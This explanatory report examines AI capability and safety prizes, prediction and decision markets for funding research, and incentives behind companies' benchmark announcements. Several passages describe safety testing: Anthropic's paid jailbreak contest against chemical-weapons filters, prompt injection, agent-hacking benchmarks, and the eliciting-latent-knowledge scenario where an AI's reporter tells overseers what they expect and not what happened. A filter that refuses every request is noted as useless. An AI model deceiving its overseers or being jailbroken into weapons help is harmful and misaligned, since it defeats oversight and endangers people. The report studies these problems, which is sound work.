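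OpenAI could not have entered Astra, because it would have had to put the model on Kaggle's computers and publish its parameters to compete for $700,000, far less than the model is worth as a secret. The prize is too small to change such a company's plans, though it can change those of students, hobbyists and start-ups. NVIDIA is an exception among large companies, and its researchers were on the winning teams of both the 2025 AIMO contest and the 2025 ARC Prize. It sells the chips that open models run on, so it loses less by giving a model away than a company that sells access to one.

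ARC Prize said in 2024 that at least seven well-funded start-ups had shifted their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and that several large laboratories had started internal projects. It didn't name them, so outsiders can't check what those teams would otherwise have done. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they publish with new models. These reports are easier to verify, and they show that the laboratories consider the scores worth advertising.

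OpenAI supplied better evidence in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the foundation's software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older moves, the score rose to 38.3%. Chollet replied that such settings were acceptable if they were available to all customers and had not been developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

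OpenAI had put staff time into a puzzle game because a rival was ahead, even though it had no chance of winning the money. The benchmark influenced how OpenAI tested and presented its model, but because the two settings already existed, it is unclear whether the benchmark also influenced what OpenAI built.

ARC-AGI may also have influenced how models are trained. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC-AGI colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained many of the puzzles, although they can't tell whether Google included them on purpose. They think this familiarity has raised scores on the first two sets by an unknown amount.

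The AIMO Prize's clearest effect is on participation. The 2024 contest drew 1,161 teams, and it was the first Kaggle contest for 392 participants (PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024)). The 2026 round drew over 4,000. Numina has released its models and data, and XTX later gave the group a €3 million research grant, more than twenty times its prize. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA system that competed alongside the 2026 Olympiad, mentions the AIMO Prize in a footnote as one of two initiatives that made the Olympiad a test for AI. This is some independent recognition, but Google's and OpenAI's gold-level results came from systems that were never eligible for the prize, and fame may have been enough to motivate both companies.

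### Whether capability prizes hasten dangerous AI

ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals for 2026. Anyone who thinks that AGI could be catastrophic, and that researchers don't yet know how to control it, has reason to object to this goal. If a prize brings AGI forward by six months, safety researchers and legislators have six months less to prepare. Contests also draw talented people into capability research, and some will stay after the contests end. The open-source rule makes the winning methods available to everyone, including careless developers.

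The usual reply is that the sums are trivial. XTX's entire fund, spread over several years, is less than a tenth of what Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost to train. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which have carried rewards of $1 million each since 2000 (Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*). OpenAI is unlikely to have attempted the problem for the prize money.

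A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a contest adds 50 person-years of research to a field of 50,000 full-time researchers. If progress is proportional to effort, the field moves 0.1% faster, which brings its results forward by about nine hours over the year. These numbers are invented, but even a tenfold error would leave the gain under four days.

Publicity weakens that argument, because a famous benchmark can attract far more effort than its prize money could buy. The foundation paid nothing for OpenAI's investigation. If ARC-AGI-3 pushed laboratories to build systems that explore and plan on their own, it may have encouraged the abilities that most worry safety researchers. The prize's defenders would have to argue that laboratories wanted those abilities anyway, since customers pay for software that completes long tasks without help. That seems likely, because Astra's score rose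 along with its results on many other tests, as one would expect from a generally stronger model.

Defenders also argue that open conditions make AI safer by spreading knowledge. Case and Danger make a version of this argument about their program, which uses no neural networks. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 a puzzle, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. They believe such cheap, readable methods could improve security and keep AI from concentrating power in a few companies. A capability contest can evidently attract people who care about safety.

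But openness helps closed laboratories too. Poetiq published the software that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, and ARC Prize expects companies to build similar improvements into their own products. Companies can use what contestants publish without publishing anything themselves. Critics also dispute that wider access is safer. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi warns that unexpected new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, particularly if closed American models did not have a large lead. On that view, a contest that helped open models catch up would do harm even if it never advanced the frontier.

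For now, frontier models are well ahead of open rivals in research mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave five systems the same ten problems. One built on GPT-6 Astra solved nine, and Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, solved none and cost about $2,000. With only one open model, this is a small test, but it suggests that full marks at the Olympiad are a poor guide to whether an open model can do a mathematician's work.

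The argument that prizes accelerate AI capabilities therefore seems weak as an objection to the prize money and stronger as an objection to the benchmark. A sponsor who shares this worry could keep the prize but reward something else, such as methods that people can inspect. Cancelling the prize money but keeping the public leaderboard would mostly discourage students and small teams.

### Prizes for safety research

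The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and their fellow organisers hoped to find problems that would grow as companies built bigger models. They reserved $100,000 for a grand prize and $20,000 each for up to five second prizes.

In one winning task, models had to judge whether someone had been right to accept a bet. For example, a man who accepts a 90% chance of losing $500 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a mistake, even if he happens to win. The prompt began with examples in which the outcome matched the quality of the decision. Larger models were more likely to learn the wrong pattern from these examples and judge the decision by its result.

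The judges gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, four in the first round and seven in the second, and no grand or second prizes. Their caution soon looked justified. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, tested the eleven tasks on a Google model trained with five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six others it fell and then recovered, and on the last it improved. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every question on the betting task right.

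The contest was cheap, and it mainly taught researchers that a trend across small models may reverse in a larger one. But a sponsor who had paid $100,000 for evidence of a lasting danger might have received evidence of a temporary fault. At least one winning topic proved to be a lasting problem: prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to process.

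In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected to the ARC Prize, ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize for ideas on how to solve a problem set in an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond that its owners can see only through a camera. If a thief sticks a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the AI's internal calculations may reflect the theft even though the picture looks fine. The owners want to train a "reporter" that answers questions based on those calculations. But a reporter that merely predicts what a person watching the screen would believe gives the same answers in every case the owners can check, so rewarding correct answers doesn't favor the reporter they want.

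Entrants proposed ways to train the honest reporter, and the judges looked for a plausible story in which each proposal would fail. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, but nobody earned that much. Most winners submitted approaches that forced the judges to think of a new counterexample. It is reasonable to pay for such approaches when a field is short of ideas, but this makes winning depend partly on the judges' imagination.

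More recent sponsors have paid for tests and attacks. In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety announced the winners of SafeBench, a $250,000 contest for new safety benchmarks, funded by Schmidt Sciences. Three benchmarks won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. AgentDojo, one of the top three, tests whether AI agents resist prompt injection. Evaluators can use Cybench, a computer-security test also in the top three, to detect a dangerous ability, but a company could also use it to train an AI to hack better, so safety prizes are not always clearly distinct from capability prizes.

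In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break filters meant to stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons. The task had eight levels, and Anthropic offered extra money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all of them. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

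### Why a safety threshold is harder to specify

One success is enough to prove that a program can do something, so Deep Blue needed to beat Kasparov in only one match. An entrant who claims that a system is safe has to show that it won't fail in any of the countless situations it might encounter, and no finite test can show that.

Statistics can help when the test resembles real use. If a system fails at a rate f, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that f is below 1 in 100,000, a sponsor needs about 3/f, or 300,000, tests in a row without a failure. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Attackers raise the failure rate further because they search for the rare requests that cause failures and then repeat them.

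Anthropic's contest avoided this problem by paying for working jailbreaks, which are as easy to verify as correct answers in mathematics. If nobody had won, however, the company would have learned only that a few hundred people had failed to find one in a week.

A sponsor who sets a passing score for safety also has to prevent useless systems from reaching it. A model that refuses every request would pass a test of whether it explains how to make a weapon, but it would help no one. In about 3,000 hours of attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, but the filters blocked far too many harmless questions. A safety prize therefore needs at least two thresholds, one for avoiding harm and one for remaining useful, and the sponsor has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

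Some of what people mean by safety can go into a scoring rule. First Proof began deducting marks for wrong proofs in October 2026, so that systems would do better to give no answer than a bad one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses w points. A system that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if

p − (1 − p)w > 0, or p > w/(1 + w).

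With w = 3, an AI system should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A prize with this rule rewards knowing when not to answer, as long as someone can mark the answers, and First Proof needed thirty experts for ten problems.

In the vault example, even thirty experts would not be enough, because they would all see the same photograph. A sponsor could set up an artificial test, hide the truth from the judges, and check the reporter's answers against it. But a model may behave differently when a real diamond is at stake, and a contestant who knows how the test works can train for it.

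## Markets used to fund or choose research

A sponsor who can't define a threshold for safe AI may still have a question about AI safety whose answer will be known later. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether a training method that makes small language models more honest will also work on much larger ones, and a laboratory has promised to test this in two years. In the meantime, the foundation could offer an information prize by subsidising a betting market on the question.

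### How an information prize pays

Hanson (1993), in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*, set out the procedure. The foundation writes the question, names a judge and puts money into an automated market maker. The foundation has no idea how the test will go, so it starts the price of Yes at 50 cents. A researcher tries the method on medium-sized models at her own expense and comes to believe it has a 90% chance of working on large ones. She buys Yes from the market maker until the price reaches 90 cents, then publishes her results. If the large test succeeds, her contracts pay more than she spent, and the difference comes out of the foundation's subsidy.

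A researcher who bets on her findings may be able to take her profit before the question is settled, by selling once the price moves. In a hypothetical example from 1990, Hanson describes a laboratory that spends about $300,000 over three years testing whether the neutrino, a particle, is heavier than a stated value. The market price implies a 4% chance that it is, but the experiment lowers the estimate to at most 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a heavy neutrino, which moves the price to 2.5%, then publishes its results and spends a few months persuading other physicists. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, the laboratory starts to sell its position, and it ends up $400,000 ahead on its trades.

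### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The size of the reward depends on how the market maker sets its prices. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adapted a method of scoring individual forecasters. Anyone may replace the market's current probability with a new one. She collects the score that the new figure earns and pays the score that the old figure would have earned. A trader who moves the price of Yes from p to q therefore gains

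b·ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money that the patron chooses. A larger b increases both the rewards and the money needed to move the price.

Suppose b is $100,000. To move the price from 50% to 90%, the researcher buys about 219,700 contracts for $160,900, or 73 cents each on average. She gains $58,800 if the method works and loses the whole $160,900 if it fails. If 90% is the right probability, she can expect

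0.9 × $58,800 − 0.1 × $160,900 = about $36,800.

She would expect the same profit if her experiments had left her 90% sure that the method would fail, because she could buy No instead. A study likely to make her 90% sure either way is worth doing if it costs less than $36,800. If it leaves her 50% sure that the method will work, she earns nothing, even if she did the work carefully.

Each trader pays off the previous trader's score, so the foundation's total payment depends only on where the price starts and ends. Suppose b is $100,000, one researcher moves the price from 50% to 70%, and another moves it from 70% to 90%. If the method works, they gain $33,600 and $25,100, which together equal what one person would have gained by making the whole move. From a starting price of 50%, the foundation can lose at most b·ln 2, or $69,300. With $1 million to spend, it would set b at about $1.44 million.

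A patron who already has an opinion about the method's chances can usually pay less by opening the market at that probability. If the foundation thinks the method has only a 10% chance of working and opens the market at 10%, it should expect to lose no more than $32,500, since traders have less uncertainty to remove. But it could lose $230,300 if the method works and traders predict that it will.

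### The same question under a grant and a prize

*Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) compares grants, prizes and subsidised markets as ways to fund a project suggested by David Levy, one of Hanson's commenters. Levy wanted to compare the effects of spending on sport and on science on a country's productivity. To get a grant, he would have to persuade expert reviewers that his plan was good. To win an ordinary prize, he would have to be first with significant statistical evidence. In a subsidised market on future productivity, he could run his analysis and trade whenever the result differed from the price.

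| | Grant | Ordinary prize | Information prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foundation chooses | A researcher and a plan | An accomplishment | A question |
| Who gets the money | The researcher it picked | The winner | Everyone who moved the price towards the answer |
| What a researcher can lose | Little | The cost of the work | The cost of the work and the money she bet |

Few graduate students could afford a one-in-ten chance of losing $160,900. Hanson expected large research laboratories to take such risks and pay their staff ordinary salaries.

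The foundation also has to choose how narrow the question should be. *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that a subsidy on the result of one specific experiment goes mainly to the people running that experiment. In the example, staff at the laboratory with the large model could trade on early results and collect most of the subsidy without doing any of the research the foundation wanted. The foundation could prevent this by closing the market before the large test begins.

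### Objections to information prizes

Another trader could read a researcher's published result and take the profit, so Hanson suggests that the researcher trade first and publish afterwards. She then has a reason to publicise the result, because convincing others moves the price in her favour. The economist Arthur Diamond objected that a shrewd scientist would bet slowly to avoid revealing what she knew. Hanson replied that the market maker could accept one large trade on the same terms as a series of small ones, and the logarithmic rule has this property.

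His answer protects whoever takes the last step before a trade, but it does much less for the team that invented the training method or the people who wrote the software everyone used to test it. Their work may have been public for years before anybody could bet on what it implied, so a foundation would probably still need to fund such work with grants. Commenters on the Overcoming Bias post also argue that betting on a future consensus encourages researchers to hide data and publish false results, although academics already have reasons to do both.

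A badly designed subsidy allows another kind of free riding. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagined a society in which science agencies added money to the betting pot, so that a loser might lose $10 while a winner gained $11. The Overcoming Bias post argues that anyone could collect the extra money by putting cash in the pot, without learning anything. Hanson's market maker avoids this by rewarding only trades that move the price towards the eventual answer.

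Long waits are a more serious difficulty. If bonds pay 4% a year, a researcher who ties up $160,900 for two years loses about $13,100 in interest, which is less than half of her expected profit. Over ten years she loses $77,300, more than twice what she expects to make. Hanson suggested denominating the contracts in shares of an investment fund, so that the stake grows during the wait. He also pointed out that 50-year-olds buy 40-year bonds because they know they can sell them, and argued that somebody has to bear the risk of slow research under any system. These are good replies if other traders will buy her contracts at a fair price. But Hanson conceded that someone might keep the price of a long-term contract wrong, hoping that better-informed traders would give up first.

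Judging can be expensive too, so Hanson proposed a lottery. Suppose a foundation subsidises 100 safety questions, each of which would need a $50,000 panel. It could draw one at random, have a panel judge it, and multiply the payouts on that question by 100, while contracts on the other 99 became worthless. The foundation would spend $50,000 on judging instead of $5 million. Researchers would get the same average reward for being right, but their payouts would depend far more on luck.

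Finally, an information prize pays for knowledge, but the sponsor may want an invention. The prize pays a researcher as much for showing that the honesty method will fail on large models as for showing that it will work, and it pays nothing for devising a better method. Hanson recommended ordinary prizes when a patron can put a value on an accomplishment, and information prizes when she can value only an answer. An inventor could also bet on her own success, though a market that allows this also lets people bet on failure and then cause it. Hanson thought that danger manageable, since investors can already bet against technology companies' shares and seldom harm the companies.

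He claimed only that information prizes were plausible, and said it was an open question whether they were more cost-effective than other funding. By the time of the Overcoming Bias post, he doubted there was much demand for them, because most people who pay for universities want prestige and credentials more than accurate beliefs. A foundation that wants to prevent AI accidents has more reason than most funders to want accuracy.

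### Choosing between two research programmes

The patron of a decision market also uses its prices to choose what to do. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) defines such a market as a way to select one of several actions based on forecasts of their consequences.

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A would build software to catch AI agents that try to break into other computers, and Programme B would look for ways to train agents not to try. The foundation wants to fund whichever would make a specified accident less likely, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers before the end of 2031. It opens two markets on that accident, one in which bets count only if it funds A and another in which they count only if it funds B. If Yes trades at 8 cents in A's market and 12 cents in B's, the foundation funds A, cancels every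 trade in B's market and returns the money. A third market, in which bets count only if it funds neither, would help it judge whether A was worth the money.

### When a conditional price reflects selection

The price in B's market is an estimate of how likely the accident is if the foundation funds B. It can differ from how likely funding B would make the accident, because the circumstances that lead the foundation to pick B may themselves make the accident more likely.

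Suppose neither programme makes any difference. The risk of an accident is either 4% or 20%, and traders consider the two equally likely. Before deciding, the foundation's directors will hear confidential news from the laboratories. Traders expect them to choose B 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The fair prices are then

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8 cents for B, and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2 cents for A.

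Programme B looks more than twice as dangerous as A, although B has no effect on the risk. Even if B cut either level of risk by a quarter, its price would be 12.6 cents, and A would still look safer. Medical records can mislead in the same way, because the patients who get the strongest treatment are often the sickest.

The directors could avoid this by publishing their news before trading ends and promising to follow the prices. But then anyone who can move a price can also influence the choice.

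### How a trader gains by steering the choice

Suppose the true risk is 8% with A and 12% with B, and the foundation will fund whichever programme has the lower price. A's contract trades at 8 cents, which is correct, and B's trades at 20 cents. A trader who knows the true risks can make nothing in A's market. In B's market, with b at $100,000, she could expect about $2,300 from moving the price down to 12 cents, but only if the foundation funds B. So she also pushes A's price up to 13 cents, and the foundation funds B. It then cancels her bets on A, so they cost her nothing. She has no stake in the decision outside the market, but her trades have led the foundation to accept a 12% risk instead of 8%.

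Another informed trader could make money by pushing A's price back down, but only if he noticed in time, which gives an advantage to whoever trades last before the decision.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single expert honest if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, as Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Brown and McCormick (2026) describe a related problem in *Carroll Mechanisms*, where they tried to design a market to help groups reason and make decisions. They couldn't find a version of its main features that met their goals without exposing the market to damaging attacks.

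### Proposed repairs

Yiling Chen and three colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get honest forecasts by choosing partly at random. The foundation might give the programme with the lower price a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance, then divide gains and losses by the probability of the programme it drew. If it drew the 5% option, gains and losses on that programme would be multiplied by 20. The trader's false bets on A would therefore cost her about $1,300 on average, and she could earn her $2,300 in B's market without them. The lottery also removes the selection problem, because the directors' private news can't affect the draw as long as the odds depend only on public prices.

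In this example, the foundation would pick the worse programme one time in twenty, so the lottery raises the risk of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The promise to follow the lottery would be much harder to keep if one option looked disastrous, and Hudson doubts that people would keep it. A trader who could normally lose $5,000 would also have to deposit $100,000 in case the foundation drew the unlikely programme.

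*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on something the decision maker can observe whichever action she takes. The foundation could run small pilots of both programmes, pay people for predicting the results, and then fund the better programme without a lottery. How well this works depends on how well the pilot results predict accidents.

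Hudson keeps the definite choice and changes how the experts earn money. Suppose Programme 1 has a 50% chance of success and Programme 2 has a 25% chance, and a single expert's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. If he is honest, the foundation picks Programme 1 and his average score is −0.69. If he says Programme 1 has only a 20% chance, the foundation picks Programme 2, whose result is easier to predict, and his average score improves to −0.56.

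Hudson would hire at least two experts and pay each his own score minus the average of the others'. For each programme, the foundation would rely on the most favourable forecast. If one expert falsely says 20% for Programme 1 and the other honestly says 50%, the foundation still picks Programme 1, and the first expert scores 0.22 less than his rival on average. An expert gains nothing by steering the foundation to a more predictable programme, because his rival's score improves just as much. An expert who exaggerates a bad programme's chances risks losing to an honest rival once the foundation tries it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum contest works.

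Hudson's proof assumes that the experts all have the same information, whereas a patron usually opens a market because people know different things. Under this assumption, each expert also expects a score of zero, so the foundation would have to pay for their research separately. His experiments used small neural networks as the experts in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to compete gave more accurate forecasts across all the actions and led to better choices than networks trained without competition. Competition also removed much of the manipulation that other networks had already learned. These results are encouraging for AI systems that advise on decisions, but they are weak evidence of how scientists with careers at stake would behave.

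The scientists who would run Programme A might accept losing a few thousand dollars in the market to win a $10 million budget. Neither joint scoring nor a lottery removes that motive. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) studies experts with such interests, and mentions no earlier method of scoring people against one another's reports that works for such experts.

### Trials in science

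The best-known trial was in psychology. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!* recounts that the economist Anna Dreber learned of Hanson's 1990 paper from Thomas Pfeiffer and in 2012 arranged to add betting markets to a large project that was repeating published experiments. Traders bet on which findings would hold up, and the blog reports that the markets predicted this far better than any individual trader did. The blog's writers are Hanson's colleagues and admirers, but the test was fair because other scientists ran the experiments and the results came soon afterwards.

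Dreber and her colleagues also used the prices to work backwards, and estimated that the typical hypothesis had only a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it. Suppose an experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. A positive result then raises the chance from 9% to

(0.09 × 0.80) / (0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.05) = 61%,

and a second positive result raises it to 96%. They suggested using market prices to decide which studies to repeat. A funder who could afford five replications would learn more from repeating findings priced near 50 cents than from those at 95.

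This was good evidence that a market can pool what scientists already know about finished papers. It didn't test whether a subsidy would lead anyone to do new research, as an information prize is meant to.

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded a larger project with a similar limitation, a forecasting market on science and technology called SciCast. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes plans for about 1,000 questions at a time and 3,000 users a month, ten times as many of each as in the team's earlier market on foreign events. But the team didn't plan to pay users, so nobody could have covered the cost of an experiment by trading there.

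It is unclear whether any funder has allocated money for AI research through an information prize or a decision market. Markets on replications would be easier to start with than markets on accidents. A foundation could subsidise bets on whether twenty published AI safety results will hold up on a newer model, pay an independent team to repeat them all, and have the answers within months. Because the team would test every result, every bet would be settled, so the foundation would not have to guess how an unfunded option would have turned out, and traders would have no cancelled bets to exploit.

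## Incentives to announce milestones

The public usually learns about AI milestones from the company that built the system. This is less careful than a market on replications, where an independent team repeats each experiment before anyone gets paid. An AI company may gain more from being seen to reach a capability threshold than from reaching it. It can get headlines for an ordinary model by choosing a flattering test, and it earns no reputation from passing a hard test if it tells nobody.

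A deadline strengthens the incentive to raise a model's score without improving the model. Suppose a company wants its model to lead a public ranking by 1 December, when it will start raising money, and has a 30% chance of succeeding. Three more weeks of training would raise the chance to 35% and improve the product. Making twenty slightly different versions, testing them all in private and entering the best scorer would raise the chance to 50%. The company might prefer the training if it had a year left, but with only three weeks it has good reason to test versions instead. Rankings have a similar effect because whoever is first gets most of the attention.

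### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI companies were testing many unreleased models at once on Arena, a leaderboard built from visitors' votes, and did not have to publish the scores of those they rejected. The study covered about 2 million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it found 27 unreleased versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller company that also competes on Arena, so they had an interest in the result.

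A company that tests many versions of a model can benefit from luck. To show this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can still benefit from noise if it is allowed to publish the higher score.

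The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions raises the best score. The paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 simulated versions in one passage, but at about 100 points for ten versions in a summary elsewhere. Both figures can't describe the same simulation, since testing more versions should add more. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

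A rough calculation that considers only luck supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Another 3,000 votes would reduce the error in that model's combined score to about 7 points, and further votes would keep shrinking it. The error therefore matters less to someone who consults the leaderboard months later. But an exchange may settle a contract only days after a release, and 11 points was also the whole gap between Google's top two models in November 2026.

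If the versions really differ, testing also finds the one that Arena's voters like best, and that advantage doesn't fade. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. But it is a benefit only if customers share the voters' preferences and can get the version that was tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place score of 1,417 for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick it had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

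Companies whose models appear more often also see more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might be smaller on Arena itself.

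LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It agreed to state the policy more clearly. It also planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would be the more thorough remedy, since readers could see how many attempts a company had needed.

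### Announcing first at the Mathematical Olympiad

Companies also compete over when to announce. The closing ceremony of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took place on 19 July. OpenAI announced its model's gold-medal score later that day, relying on its own graders. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, after the official marking.

The Olympiad's organisers had asked AI companies to delay announcing their results so that the students could enjoy their success first, but accounts differ on how long the delay was meant to be. Harmonic, a start-up with its own mathematics system, said that the Olympiad's board had asked for no results before 28 July. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the organiser his team spoke to had asked only that they wait until the ceremony was over, and that they had done so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his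 company had respected the board's request and had since received permission to publish.

OpenAI published its model's proofs so other mathematicians could check them. There is no good reason to think its graders were too generous, but OpenAI got two days of attention for being first, while Google had to wait for marks outsiders could trust more. If people remember only the first announcement, a company loses by waiting for an independent grader. The organisers could do little about this, because OpenAI had not entered the official grading and wanted nothing they could withhold.

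### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. On the same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

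Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose answers OpenAI would not see. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the organization should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

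In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and the set of problems had changed. But readers in December didn't know that OpenAI owned the test, and they would probably have treated its reported score of 25% more cautiously if they had.

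### Payoffs larger than any bet or prize

Companies have much more money at stake than these contests or the betting markets offer. Anthropic filed to go public in the autumn of 2026. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares, and people familiar with the plans expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a well-timed result made investors willing to pay 1% more for those shares, Anthropic would collect about $1 billion more, nearly five times the volume of all fifteen monthly contests on the top AI company.

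The 1% figure is invented, and nobody appears to have measured how much a benchmark result adds to a company's value. Investors in Anthropic can also look at its revenue, which Mint reports grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A leaderboard probably matters more for a start-up without sales. Still, Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using the Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, which is a stronger motive than any betting market could provide.

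### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, OpenAI could have changed what Microsoft was entitled to under their partnership by declaring that it had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is too vague to settle a commercial dispute, and *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that OpenAI's own board could decide whether the company had built AGI.

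The two companies later agreed on a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This gave Microsoft considerable protection, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. But the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and people could disagree about whether they were able to long before the profits were earned.

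| Period | How the companies would decide | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| From 2023 | The systems had to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | The revenue share, exclusive rights, and access to research methods before 2030 |
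| From 27 April 2026 | No AGI test | Nothing that either company has announced |

In October 2025 the companies reduced what Microsoft could lose. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had won significant concessions.

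OpenAI still had a strong reason to want AGI verified early. The revenue share was 20%, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). If OpenAI sold $30 billion of products a year, each year by which it brought verification forward would save it $6 billion. Microsoft would lose that $6 billion, but it also owned about 27% of OpenAI. If the saving made OpenAI worth $6 billion more, Microsoft's stake would gain about $1.6 billion, leaving Microsoft about $4.4 billion worse off. For comparison, a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total through the relationship (Quartz, 2026).

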